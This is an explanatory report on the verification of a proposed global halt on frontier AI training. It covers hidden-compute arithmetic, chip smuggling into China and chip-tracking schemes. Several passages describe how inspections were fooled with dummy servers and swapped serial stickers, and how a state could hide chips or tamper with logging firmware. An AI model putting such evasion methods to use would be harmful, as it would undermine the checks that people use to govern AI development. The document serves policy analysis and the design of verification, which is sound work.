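# Hidden compute and chip smuggling as threats to a global AI halt

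## How much hidden compute would it take to break a halt?

A global halt on frontier AI training is a proposed international agreement under which states would stop training AI models above a set size and check that other states had stopped too. No such agreement is in force. The existing drafts rely largely on controlling the specialised chips used to train AI models, so the most obvious way to cheat would be to hide some of those chips from inspectors. "Compute" means both the calculating capacity of AI chips and the amount of calculation a task uses. Hidden compute is capacity that its owner has not declared. How much hidden compute a halt could tolerate depends on how many chips a forbidden model needs, how many would escape a search, and how quickly better methods reduce the number needed.

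### Why the drafts control chips

Developers train a model by feeding it vast amounts of text and other data and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, in response. The work is almost entirely arithmetic and is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, the chip the field uses as its standard of comparison, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. A single H100 working at a realistic pace would need some 240 years to train DeepSeek-V3, so developers run thousands of chips side by side.

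Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy software, and new methods spread once they are published, but chips are expensive physical objects, and very few firms can make good ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) bases its proposal on this bottleneck. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. China is the main exception, with a young supply chain of its own that already produces some notable AI chips.

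Scher and his co-authors work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, is among the most detailed proposed. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because people have already downloaded many of them and no government can recall those copies.

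A limit on training is hard to enforce unless someone monitors the chips, so the draft also requires owners to register every linked group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many.

MIRI's proposed limits are strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name a threshold for banned training. The three besides MIRI's set it at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's team chose a figure slightly below the training compute of the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin for better training methods.

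Wherever the threshold is set, inspectors have three tasks. They must find the chips that already exist, follow new ones from the factory to a registered site, and check what the registered ones are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, argue that a halt would fail first at finding existing chips. As a crude last resort for the other two tasks, governments can stop production at the handful of factories that matter and cut the power to data centers they know about, but they can't switch off a cluster they haven't found. If the tracking of new chips works, the hidden stock can't grow after the agreement starts. Inspectors would then be searching for chips that went missing before that date, plus any that later slipped past them.

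Under MIRI's timetable for that search, inspectors would watch clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from day one, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day one hundred. They would take about two years to reach the rest, down to clusters of 16.

### From chips to days

The time a hidden cluster needs for a given training run comes from one division:

time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilization)

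Speed here is the chip's peak rate, 990 × 10^12 operations per second for an H100. Utilization is the share of that peak that a real run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Forty percent is a reasonable figure. Sixteen H100s then deliver 16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, and 10^24 divided by that is roughly 160 million seconds, which is five years. The same sum for larger clusters gives:

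| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, such as two years instead of five for the 16 chips, because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on the H100. This 2.5-fold difference is small compared with the differences between the rows.

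The row for 16 chips explains why the draft leaves small clusters alone. Someone with a rack of hardware in a garage could cross the ban on new training only after years of uninterrupted running. (The lower limit on retraining existing models is less comfortable: the same rack would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months.)

Ten thousand chips, by contrast, would cross the 10^24 threshold in three days, probably before anyone could react. Under MIRI's draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of both the United States and China, and the host country then has 24 hours to grant access. Inspectors would have to find a cluster of this size before the run began, because they could not rely on interrupting it.

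But whether a training run breaks the legal limit is a poor measure of its danger. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many of them free to download, so a cheat who spent three days and took great risks to train one more would gain little. Surpassing the models that existed before the halt would take a much larger run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts that year's frontier training runs at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run would take most of a year on ten thousand chips, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies time to expose it, but less than a week on half a million.

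All these figures are minimum times. They cover one successful run and leave out the failed attempts and smaller trials that come before it. They also assume the chips are in one place with fast connections between them. A cheat who spread the chips across many sites would lose some efficiency.

### How many chips would escape

Nobody knows how large the hidden stock would be. Responding to the objection that states would sign the agreement and then cheat, a member of the MIRI team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden. Some would be chips that owners hid before the agreement began. Others might be gaming processors bought in bulk and adapted, though purchases on that scale would be fairly easy to notice.

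This figure is an acknowledged guess from people who want the agreement to happen. The other available figure is not reassuring. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips without a known owner, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents would finish a 10^26 run in about three days. Smuggling alone could account for much of that million, as Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

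The smallest hidden stock in this range would need most of a year to match the larger training runs of 2025, while the largest could do it in days. Even the smallest is more than enough to break MIRI's own 10^24 limit.

The team expects the stock to shrink over time. Chips fail, and a hidden project cannot openly order replacements. Inspectors also keep searching, and any technician or supplier who knows about the site could report it. Both effects are plausible, but the team knows of no good estimate of how fast chips fail in use, so it is unclear whether a hidden cluster would halve in three years or ten.

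### Better methods multiply what is hidden

A faster trend, called algorithmic progress, counteracts this slow decline. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute, through better model designs and better training data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

At the lowest of those estimates, a factor of 3 a year, 10,000 hidden chips can do the work of 30,000 after one year and 90,000 after two. A run that would have taken them 290 days at the start takes about a month after two years. Wear and searches would have to remove two thirds of the hidden chips every year to cancel this out. At a factor of 60, the 10,000 chips match 600,000 after one year, and the number of chips that escaped the first search hardly matters any more.

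Progress can also be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind almost all current language models, by itself cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the slow rate. Inspectors would have little warning of another such advance.

The same arithmetic applies to the small clusters that the agreement deliberately exempts. If methods improve threefold each year, the registration limit has to fall to a third of its level each year to give the same protection, from 16 H100s to about five and then to fewer than two. At some point, an ordinary home computer would be powerful enough to be dangerous. MIRI's team doubts that governments could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

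These projections may overstate progress under a halt, because the historical rates come from years in which thousands of well-funded researchers worked in the open with more chips every year. A halt would end those conditions, but it is uncertain how much progress would slow, which is why the draft restricts research as well as training.

### Restricting research

The research ban covers methods that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The authors concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that AI improves through better methods as well as more compute, so a limit on compute alone would still let better methods advance it. Barnett, also a co-author of the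 draft treaty, thinks governments would probably need a restriction of this kind for any halt of more than a few months.

The evidence mostly suggests that controlling chips would not also control research, even though testing new ideas takes chips. In a 2025 study, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the main phase of training that went into two leading open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much hardware each had required. About two thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the size of cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, and half would have been possible under a cap of eight. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, trained all its models on one machine with less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

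Barnett could count only the experiments that papers reported, and failed ones may have used far more compute. The catalogue also leaves out methods from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not publish them. The hardware used to develop the median innovation was doubling every year, and if that trend continued, it would reach around 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap on chips might then slow research more than it would have in the past.

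Small experiments also don't settle whether an idea still works at full size. MIRI's draft tries to use this by having inspectors compare the code for any run above 10^22 FLOP with a list of approved methods, so a covert team could not test a new method at that scale on registered chips without revealing it. A team with a few thousand hidden chips would avoid this check. The chips would be too slow to train a frontier model in reasonable time, but the team could still use them to find out which new methods are worth using.

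The draft relies on watching people for the rest. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and the number whose work is critical is probably in the hundreds. Interviews, checks on where they work and auditors inside former AI laboratories could cover a group of that size. One member of the team guessed that progress would drop to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped.

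### When the researchers are also software

That plan assumes that people do the research. The MIRI team's argument for it explicitly relied on AI systems not yet being good enough to drive progress, and the team acknowledged that verification would become harder if this changed. By November 2026, it had begun to change.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing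 over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the finding is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones).

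Hidden chips could also run AI programmers and experimenters during a halt. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but Barnett points out that the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few. If one copy takes eight chips, a hidden stock of 10,000 could run 1,250 copies around the clock. Inspectors could not monitor these copies as they might monitor human researchers, through interviews and changes of employer. The model would be easy to keep, since the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. There is also no known way to prove to another government that every copy of a model has been deleted.

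METR's doubling can't be applied directly to a covert project. Anthropic has a very large supply of chips for testing what its models suggest, whereas a hidden cluster would have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and their experiments. A covert team might also lack the best models, unless it belonged to a state whose own companies had built them.

Still, the change undermines one provision of the draft. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep running existing models on registered chips, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research by much. They accept that models that could automate a substantial part of AI development would require controls on use as well as training. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters big enough to run such a model. These may be far smaller than the clusters needed to train one, and small clusters are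 the hardest to find.

### Three inspections or seven

A government deciding whether to sign would thus be uncertain about the size of the hidden stock by a factor of fifty and about the rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of twenty. Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem in the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept, rather than on seismological grounds, and the Soviets also considered how much foreign access they would allow, since an inspector might be a spy.

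Technical arguments did not settle the debate over a nuclear test ban, because both sides had valid ones. An explosion inside a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to hiding a test this way, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the work secret. In a debate over hidden compute, each side can likewise choose favourable assumptions that published estimates don't rule out. An opponent of a halt can assume 500,000 missing chips and sixtyfold yearly progress, and conclude that the chips would be equivalent to 30 million H100s after one year. A supporter can assume 10,000 chips, steady wear and an effective research ban, and conclude that the problem would shrink every year.

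MIRI's draft also limits inspections, to 20 surprise inspections per country per year, and describes its figures as best guesses that negotiators would revise. The 1963 negotiators never agreed on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The treaty they signed that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it still allowed underground tests, because a ban on those would have required inspections.

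## What chip smuggling into China shows

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best AI chips out of China. This is the most thorough test so far of whether a government can track chips after they ship, which a halt would also require. Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. That does not settle whether a state could evade a halt, because export controls and a halt would differ in who enforces the rules and what violators have to hide.

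### Four years of export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the rules to more chips. Nvidia designed a weaker model, the H20, to stay within the limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. In August 2026 Nvidia still could not sell its faster B300 to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

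Rules for the rest of the world changed more often. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system, so companies could still ship restricted chips to major trading hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia without asking the US government for permission.

That changed on 19 November 2026. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that enforces export controls, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. BIS chose the five countries because it saw an "unacceptable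 risk of diversion" there, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The rule also restricts renting. Until November, a Chinese company could usually rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data center over the internet without breaking US law. A data center now needs a licence for its chips if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Where an operator links several sites, the limit applies to their combined total. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

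The rule is too new to judge. All the smuggling described below began while the transit countries were still open.

### How diversion works

Diversion means redirecting a legally sold chip to a buyer or country barred from having it. A front company orders servers, the computers that hold the chips, in a country where the sale is allowed. Its paperwork names a false end user, and brokers there or elsewhere send the servers on to China. The original seller may notice nothing wrong. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with papers that appeared valid.

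*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes small and large versions of this scheme. In the small version, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the large version, smugglers set up a working cloud company in a third country, buy in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and pass on part of each delivery. The large version is harder to catch because an inspector who visits will find a real data center with real customers and thousands of chips in the expected place.

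Once the chips reach China, selling them is legal, so traders can advertise openly. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities sellers gave added up to around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers considered those quantities unreliable.

### Estimates of the total

Chip smuggling into China still looked small in October 2023. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that year's total at hundreds of chips, or possibly the low thousands. It forecast that smugglers with links to China could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year if they tried. The researchers had little data, and their simulations ranged from hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands.

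Later estimates fell in the upper part of that range. In CNAS's June 2025 report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. This is the median of a model that extrapolates from known cases, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Epoch also estimated that the amount smuggled per year grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of that increase came from faster chips, since the number of chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000.

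Epoch reached its figure in two ways. The first starts outside China, with known cases of diversion. Its researchers used indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 to add up the chips that had allegedly gone missing or reached smugglers. The total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced it because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

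This last step causes most of the uncertainty. Epoch assumes that the known cases cover between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a median of about 25 percent. (A footnote gives the upper limit as 60 percent.) If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really did reach China, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent. No data on chip smuggling supports a particular rate, so Epoch took guidance from other offences, such as tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent.

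The second method starts with the resale market inside China. Epoch multiplied the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each one sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

The agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent. Several brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may be ones that American prosecutors say went missing. Epoch averaged the two estimates, which made the final interval narrower than either method gave alone. If the methods share errors, the true uncertainty is wider than Epoch's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

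A more recent figure points towards the upper half of the interval. According to the news site AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so this would be about a million H100s, or more in H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer models.

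### What the inspectors saw

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine tenths of the chips in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, measured by computing speed. Courts have settled very little about either case. Both are better evidence about inspections than about the total amount of smuggling.

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with it, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023. Epoch notes that the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China, though prosecutors also allege that most of the servers a front company ordered went there.

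The front company had to pass at least two checks. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in storage, which would hold about 17,000 chips at the usual eight per server. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. One auditor was away during the check, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. In December, a Commerce Department officer inspected the servers. Prosecutors say that a broker named Willy Sun and others swapped serial-number stickers the night before, and that Sun then answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

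AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to break export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the charges against the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in 2027. The third defendant, a former manager in Taiwan, is at large. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

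If the allegations are true, both inspections failed because the inspectors checked that boxes with the right labels were in the right building but never made the servers compute anything. Even a simple computing test would have exposed a dummy server.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows a different weakness. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most AI developers use) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch, which took these figures from press reports, treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled, but its model also allows for none of them having gone to China. The uncatalogued chips could be in a warehouse or at a site that nobody visited.

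The US government has not explained the gap. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (US Department of Justice, 2026) gives the official history. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open on 17 November 2026. The statement mentions no charges against Megaspeed.

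How officials handled the case is in dispute. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, Commerce stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The two departments issued a statement complaining of inaccurate reporting but did not name this claim. Democrats in Congress have asked for the records. More than two years after the investigation began, the public still does not know where 50,000 chips are or whether they are missing.

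A smaller case in Taiwan shows how an insider can get around an inspection rule. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia and two employees of Super Micro, over an attempt to send 130 servers to China. Seventy-four arrived, 50 of them through Indonesia, and the other 56 never left Taiwan. Company staff were supposed to visit anyone buying more than eight such servers. Prosecutors accuse the Nvidia manager of approving the release of the chips anyway. These are also allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its employees.

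Taiwanese law was of limited help against the smuggling. *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026) reports that sending the servers from Taiwan to China is not directly illegal in Taiwan, although US rules still apply to them.

The number of chips smugglers have admitted to sending is far smaller than any of the estimates. For example, a plea deal in a case against the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

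### Would a halt fail in the same way?

The smuggling record supports some pessimism about a halt. The main safeguards were sales paperwork and occasional visits, and they failed to stop hundreds of thousands of chips from being smuggled. Enforcement was also slow. Almost two and a half years passed between the alleged start of the Super Micro scheme and the first charges, while a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than ten months. A halt would also make hidden chips more valuable. Epoch attributes part of the growth in smuggling during 2025 to tighter controls, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to the black market. Resale prices there can reach twice what the manufacturer charges.

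Smuggled chips would also be hard to add to a register later. Nvidia's records may show that it sold a chip to a cloud company in Singapore, but not which broker bought it next or which Chinese data center has it now. An inspector who starts from the sales records will find the front company, but perhaps no chips.

But the export controls were weakly enforced. BIS had a 2025 budget of $191 million to cover every kind of export it controls, and only part of that paid for enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably earned more than twice the annual enforcement budget from three reported deals. In 2021, BIS made about 1,000 checks on buyers worldwide, covering all controlled goods. It also had no reliable record of where chips were supposed to be, so it could not easily notice when one was missing.

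Better checks need not cost much. In 2023 CNAS proposed a register of exported chips and random inspections of the chips on it. If a share N/S of the chips has gone missing, the number of checks needed to find at least one missing chip with probability p is:

checks = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, 229 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If 10,000 were missing out of 20 million, roughly the number of chips in the world today, it would take about 4,600 checks to have the same chance. CNAS expected a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year to cost $10–12 million annually. Owners would post the selected chips to a nearby US office at short notice, which would make dummy servers useless. The method only works for chips on the register, so it would expose a front company that had declared its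 purchases and then sold them, but it could not find a chip that had disappeared before the register began.

China had no wish to help enforce the US controls, and buyers there could shop for restricted chips online. If China joined a halt, it would presumably outlaw that trade and have its police and customs officers enforce the ban, which would make private smuggling much harder. Chinese enforcement would be less of an obstacle if the government itself wanted to cheat, and the smuggling record offers little evidence about that case. CNAS found in 2023 that independent traders, rather than state-backed networks, seemed to be behind most of the smuggling.

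Smuggling chips is also easier than secretly training a forbidden model during a halt, so evidence of smuggling does not show that such training could be hidden. A smuggler must hide a shipment for a few days or weeks and can then sell it in small lots to many buyers. Someone training a forbidden model has to gather thousands of chips, or link them across sites, and supply them with power and staff for months.

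Watching a few very large buyers would have covered most of the alleged diversion in the known cases. This gives only limited reason for optimism, because investigators and journalists are most likely to find large schemes, and the undiscovered part of the trade may consist of many small deals.

Epoch's median of 660,000 and the MIRI team member's guess of up to 500,000 measure different things, so the higher figure does not show that the guess is too low. The guess was for chips that would escape a halt. Epoch counted chips that entered China in breach of American law, many of which may now be running in ordinary commercial data centers. A government that joined a halt could declare its smuggled chips along with the rest, and it would have little reason not to if the agreement promised not to punish anyone for smuggling them. It could also hide chips that it had bought legally or made itself.

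Even a fairly honest declaration could leave out a dangerous number of chips. If China declared 90 percent of Epoch's median estimate, 66,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about six weeks. Inspectors could not check China's declaration against delivery records, because those records list buyers in other countries. They would have to add up every country's declaration and compare the total with the number of chips ever made. If the total fell short, they would know that chips were missing but not which country had them.

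## Tracking chips and checking what they run

A register of declared chips does not show what their owners do with them. The same hardware can simulate the weather, answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. A halt therefore needs a way to check the work of declared chips as well as a complete list of them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design for both that later work still builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

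### Logs, training records and a list of owners

Shavit's first measure would have each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, copy the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments, for example about once every ten days. Each copy would hold only part of a large model, because large models don't fit in one chip's memory and developers divide the weights among many chips. The owner would keep the copy, and the firmware would keep only a hash, a short string computed from the copy that works like a fingerprint. An inspector could later check whether a set of weights matches the hash but couldn't reconstruct the weights from it. The timing has to be random, or the owner could load harmless weights just before each copy.

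Inspectors can learn little from a hash alone, so the owner also has to keep a record of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, they ask for the matching record. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they pick a few stretches between saved versions, train again on the same data and check whether the result is close to the next saved version. They do this on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, so they learn whether the record is genuine without seeing the data or the model.

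No one yet knows how to make this step reliable. Researchers have fooled an earlier version of the test, and a government might use more computing power on a false record than on the forbidden run. Shavit suggests some partial defences. Owners could commit to their data and settings before a run starts, when they can't know which weights the chip will log. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does in nuclear inspections.

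The firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until someone solves this. Under a halt, chip owners would have an obvious reason to claim the exemption.

Third, governments would monitor the supply chain to build a directory of who owns each chip. Without it, an owner could train models on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

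### How many inspections it takes

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the listed chips, as with CNAS's random checks of exported chips. If 1 percent of the listed chips took part in a forbidden run, 300 inspections would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. A run of a given size needs a fixed number of chips, so as the world stock grows, those chips become a smaller share of it and inspectors would need to check more chips for the same chance of finding one.

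Shavit also accounts for chips that took part in a run but logged nothing. A chip that logs one copy every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one during a 30-day run. The figures below are the number of inspections needed per year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

| Training run | FLOP | One owner with 100,000 H100s | World stock of 10 million H100s |
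|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, scaled to 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, scaled to 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The right-hand column matters most for a halt, because a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to one run. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

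A stricter limit would require many more inspections. With MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP and today's roughly 20 million chips, Shavit's method gives about 1.5 million inspections a year, even if every chip were only as fast as an H100. That would take about 1,500 inspectors.

Shavit assumes that every chip runs at full speed, which understates how easily inspectors would catch a forbidden run. At a realistic 40 percent of full speed, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and inspectors would find one sooner. Two other assumptions make the scheme look better than it is. The 90 percent figure applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a log from before a run crosses the limit doesn't show anything illegal. And inspectors may catch the run only after it has finished, when the owner may already have copied the model. They could catch it earlier by aiming to detect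 runs at a fraction of the limit, but that would require more inspections.

Each inspection would be more thorough than the visits in the Super Micro case. The inspector would read the serial number from the chip itself, so new stickers would not disguise it. The inspector would then collect the log and look for signs of tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centers could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

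As with CNAS's register, random checks can't find a chip that is missing from the list, so the scheme depends on a complete directory.

### Following chips from the factory

The directory is easiest to start at the plants that make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could produce chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient AI training. Inspectors could film the key machines continuously and count the wafers, the silicon discs on which plants print the chips. Other companies then cut up the wafers and package the chips. There are more of these companies than plants, so Shavit wants a record of every handover, with the last holder responsible for anything that disappears. Each finished chip would be listed under its owner's name, and the owner would have to report any sale or breakdown.

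Companies have tracked chips on a small scale by having employees watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is too expensive for millions of chips.

Because so few companies supply the industry, inspectors could also check their count of chips against suppliers' sales. ASML's deliveries of lithography machines show where a new plant for the most advanced chips could appear. Each model of AI chip needs a fixed amount of high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could use the three main memory makers' sales to estimate how many chips were made and compare that with their own count.

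China's own production weakens both counts. Chips from Chinese plants never pass through TSMC, so inspectors would need access to factories inside China, where they would be under the authority of the government they were inspecting. An unreported batch would never enter the directory. If Chinese firms also learned to make advanced lithography machines and memory in quantity, inspectors would lose the evidence from outside China too.

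A state with its own factories could also tamper with the chips, for instance by adding a hidden way to switch off the logging. Nobody can repair such a flaw once the chip is in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a recent survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. China would have the same worry about tampering in American designs.

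### Timing a chip's reply

A directory records where a chip should be, and location verification uses technical means to check that the chip is roughly there. The most detailed early study of this is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

They reject satellite positioning, because anyone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment and the real signal may not reach a chip inside a data center. Their preferred method uses a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

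maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200,000 km/s

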